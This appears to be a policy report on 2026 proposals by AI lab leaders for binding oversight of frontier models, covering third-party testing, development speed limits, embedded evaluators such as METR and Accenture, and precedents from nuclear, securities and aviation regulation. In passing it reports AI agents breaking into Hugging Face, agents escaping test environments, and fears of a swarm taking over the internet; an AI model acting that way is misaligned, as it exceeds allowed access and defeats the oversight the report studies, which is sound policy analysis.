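As in 2023, companies face no direct consequences for breaking their commitments. The accord is most likely to be enforced indirectly, through shareholder lawsuits. Shareholders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic could sue if their company falsely told investors it had passed an audit. OpenAI, which is private and has had the most publicised break-ins, faces less of this pressure.

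## The companies' 2026 plans for binding oversight

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own standards and, apparently, its own auditor. In 2026 the heads of the three leading labs published plans for laws that would take some of these choices away from the companies. Amodei's plan is the most detailed, and it became stricter between June and November.

### Amodei's proposals from June to November

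In June Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted Congress to regulate the models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates planes. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

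Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would require each developer to publish a report on its models' risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, examine the strongest models, question the company and publish a review stating any disagreements. The developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a government agency. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

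Anthropic offered legislators several ways to block a dangerous model. Under one of its suggested safeguards, the agency could act only if the developer had skipped a required step, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or lacked enough time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own view of the danger would not be enough. This would protect a company from officials with a grudge, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. But if a lenient evaluator called a dangerous model safe, the government would have to discredit the evaluator before it could stop the model.

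In September Amodei turned from the testing of finished models to the way companies build them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
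- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He put the evaluators first because a company has little reason to respect a limit on pace if nobody can check whether its competitors do.

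In his November essay, he turned these ideas into five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or government-licensed private testers would test the models, and the government could stop training and internal use as well as release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The last two principles are a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader rule to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

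Amodei suggests one form of speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next. Suppose the next model would take six months to build with the old model's help, and the new model doubles the speed of the work. Without a wait, the job takes three months. With a 90-day wait, the company does half the work with the old model during the wait and the other half with the new model in six weeks, so the job takes four and a half months. If the new model made the work ten times faster, the job would take 18 days without the wait and 99 days with it.

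The rule would therefore cause little delay when AI speeds up research slightly, and would have the most effect on the runaway process that Amodei fears. With a slight speedup, the 14 days that Anthropic already waits would delay the company by only a week.

A company might avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, since the rule would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

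### What Altman and Hassabis proposed

The plans Altman and Hassabis published in mid-2026 have much in common with Amodei's. According to Constantin, all three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. All three want the United States to lead, but they disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release outright.

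OpenAI's plan would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing testing body, its main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. A commentary from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the duties listed in the plan must be carried out in sequence and have prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. For example, companies cannot publish comparable safety reports until somebody has designed a common test, and CAISI cannot design one until it has hired people who know how.

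The plan was still a large change for Altman, who had opposed compulsory government approval in 2025. It requires an outside test, followed by a decision from a body that can restrict access, which is fairly close to compulsory government approval.

In November, Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling on how capable AI may become relative to people. Unlike Amodei's speed limit, the ceiling would stop progress once a model reached it, until someone raised it. It is also harder to define, because some abilities are more dangerous than others. Computers have beaten people at chess for decades without endangering anyone, but a ceiling on average ability could still allow a model that is dangerously good at hacking. The memo would restrain OpenAI only if the ceiling were lower than the level the company would otherwise reach.

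The table compares the plans. A dash marks an unknown.

| | Amodei, June | Amodei, November | Altman and Hassabis, mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the standards | Developers write their own safety frameworks, and the government sets standards for evaluators | Government agencies would license private testers | One US-led body |
| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator, or eventually a government agency | Government agencies, licensed private testers or both | Independent outsiders, with CAISI as the main government evaluator in OpenAI's plan |
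| Who pays | The government or a common industry fund, as options | — | — |
| Who can stop a model | A government agency, directly or through the courts | The government, including during training and internal use | The same body, by restricting access |
| Penalty | Fines linked to worldwide revenue, and a ban on new releases until the company corrects the violation | Blocked training, internal use or release | — |

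### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic began admitting evaluators before a law required it. On 18 September it chose Accenture, a consulting company, and on 15 October it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

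Ordinary outside testers usually see a model when it is nearly finished. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk to staff. This would make it much harder to hide a problem by fixing only what the final test measures.

Of the two evaluators, METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic pays Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no customer has deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than Accenture. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said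 that evaluators need, among other things, financial and operational independence from the company they evaluate, a requirement Accenture does not meet very well.

METR has fairly strong rights to publish. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR's first large report, of 5 November, showed how much difference this makes.

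The report was about whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

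Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible whether a company wants to slow the AI race or win it.

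METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But METR's report would not meet the higher standard that Anthropic had proposed in June for developers' own risk reports, under which the public should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion.

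METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic could easily have left this out. But the disagreement did Anthropic little harm, and METR has not yet had to say that a product worth billions of dollars should stay off the market.

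No law requires Anthropic to keep METR on site. Asking METR to leave after a harsh report would embarrass the company but would not break any rule. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, which he linked to his contact with METR, may have made his former colleagues more careful about what they tell evaluators.

### Karpf's objections and METR's independence

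Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic and that Amodei could revise any part that hindered the company. Karpf also accuses Amodei of asking the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. This accusation is hard to reconcile with the June proposal to let the government block models. In November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could put the public at risk.

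Karpf is more persuasive about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that the arrangement works for banks only because the government requires it and can impose severe fines.

Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. They need the same skills as Anthropic's own staff, and he has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, he expects the money to come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. If they earn $80,000, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually, which would give them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested that evaluators might have to observe a cooling-off period before changing jobs, which would reduce this incentive.

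Karpf thinks the arrangement resembles the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books. Andersen's accountants had permanent offices at Enron, and several had left Andersen to work there. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing. The $52 million was less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue, but the partners and the Houston office in charge of the account depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did.

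The comparison fits Accenture better than METR. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, at $200 million a year, the money would be only about 0.3 percent of its annual revenue. But it could matter a great deal to Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work.

METR's critics worry more about friendships and donors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw. METR also accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars.

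Gyges also traces METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from. More recently, according to Gyges, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof.

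METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier companies. It uses the free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports on companies. Its donors include the Pew and Packard foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute.

Other evaluators have looser rules. Transluce, another nonprofit, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees. METR's rules protect it from that kind of dependence, but they cannot do much about friendships between its staff and the companies' employees.

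METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR also depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the project, which let companies leave silently. Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same problem in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* explains that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be kind, and that the standard can neither prevent this nor catch pending job offers.

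METR wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges's criticism is therefore stronger against Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than against METR itself.

We are less convinced by Gyges's further argument that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company of thousands. In 2012 the main US regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan Chase, or one for every 4,000 employees. Six METR staff at Anthropic amount to about one for every 850 employees. But the bank examiners could demand documents by law, and they still overlooked a trading strategy until newspapers wrote about it. That strategy lost the bank more than $6 billion. More staff and legal powers would help METR, but a company that wants to hide something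 will still have an advantage.

### Delegated oversight in other industries

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it presents them to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

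The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could have turned the public against every plant. Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and its top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had more effect once the government had shown that it would close a plant.

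An institute like INPO could work for frontier AI companies because they also share a reputation. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing each other how they ran their reactors. Inspectors from a competitor would learn the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

Finance offers a model for companies that do compete. Since 1938, US law has allowed securities brokers to police themselves through a private association under a public supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The association, now called FINRA, examines brokers and can fine or expel them. Brokers must fund it through fees and cannot choose a more lenient examiner. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

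In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to police the dealers, and the association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

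Because researchers had access to the price data, Christie and Schultz could catch what the association had missed. Nobody could check METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models in this way, since most of the key evidence is secret. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report a few standard figures, such as how often its agents break out of their test environments.

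The FAA, which Amodei chose as his model, has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. Many of these employees once reported directly to the FAA, but from 2009 Boeing managed the ones who worked for it.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave flight-control software more power to push the nose down, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. The software could act on a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 percent had perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

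The Boeing representatives had the access and expertise required for the job, but their employer needed the plane approved. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they could still lose their access if Anthropic disliked their work. If Congress requires embedded evaluators, it should therefore let a regulator appoint and dismiss them.

Anthropic's June framework has some of the features that worked elsewhere. It suggests a common industry fund, random assignment of the best evaluators to companies, and eventually a government agency that can do the evaluations itself. But that agency could be much weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the FAA if Congress also adopted the safeguard that ties it to the findings of others. The Commission can close a plant on its own judgement, and the FAA can ground a plane.

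### The alternatives and what the companies oppose

Amodei also mentions "regulatory markets" in his June essay, an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have promoted. The government would decide what results it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require every AI company to hire one. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than the civil service and would have a reason to invent better tests.

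The regulators also have a reason to be lenient, since the companies choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping". Assigning regulators to companies at random would solve it, but the regulators would no longer compete for clients, which is supposed to be the advantage of a market.

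Anthropic accepts liability, the alternative Sacks prefers, as long as it comes with regulation. OpenAI's record is less clear, because it supported the Illinois bill that contained a liability shield and later disowned the shield.

Governments could also do more with the laws they have. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm. This would not require new legislation, though it would work better against a company that lied about its safety tests than against one that disclosed it was taking a dangerous risk. Anthropic's framework would add a specific ban on false statements about safety, so the company does not object to that kind of enforcement.

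The companies most clearly oppose a ban or a general pause. Amodei argues that either could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive the world of great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Altman and Brockman also want to keep building. Both companies have a financial reason as well, since a 90-day wait would delay some of their revenue and a ban on more capable models would end much of the growth their investors are paying for.

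Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, just as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This supports his plan to slow down, but it also removes one of the better arguments against a pause. His opposition to a pause now depends more on China and on his confidence that companies can use the time well while they keep building.

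Amodei does allow for stricter rules later. In June he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials that can be made into weapons, and would then threaten all of humanity. Governments inspect such materials with their own staff or through an international agency. If Amodei is right, evaluators who work at a company's invitation will be a poor substitute for that kind of inspection.
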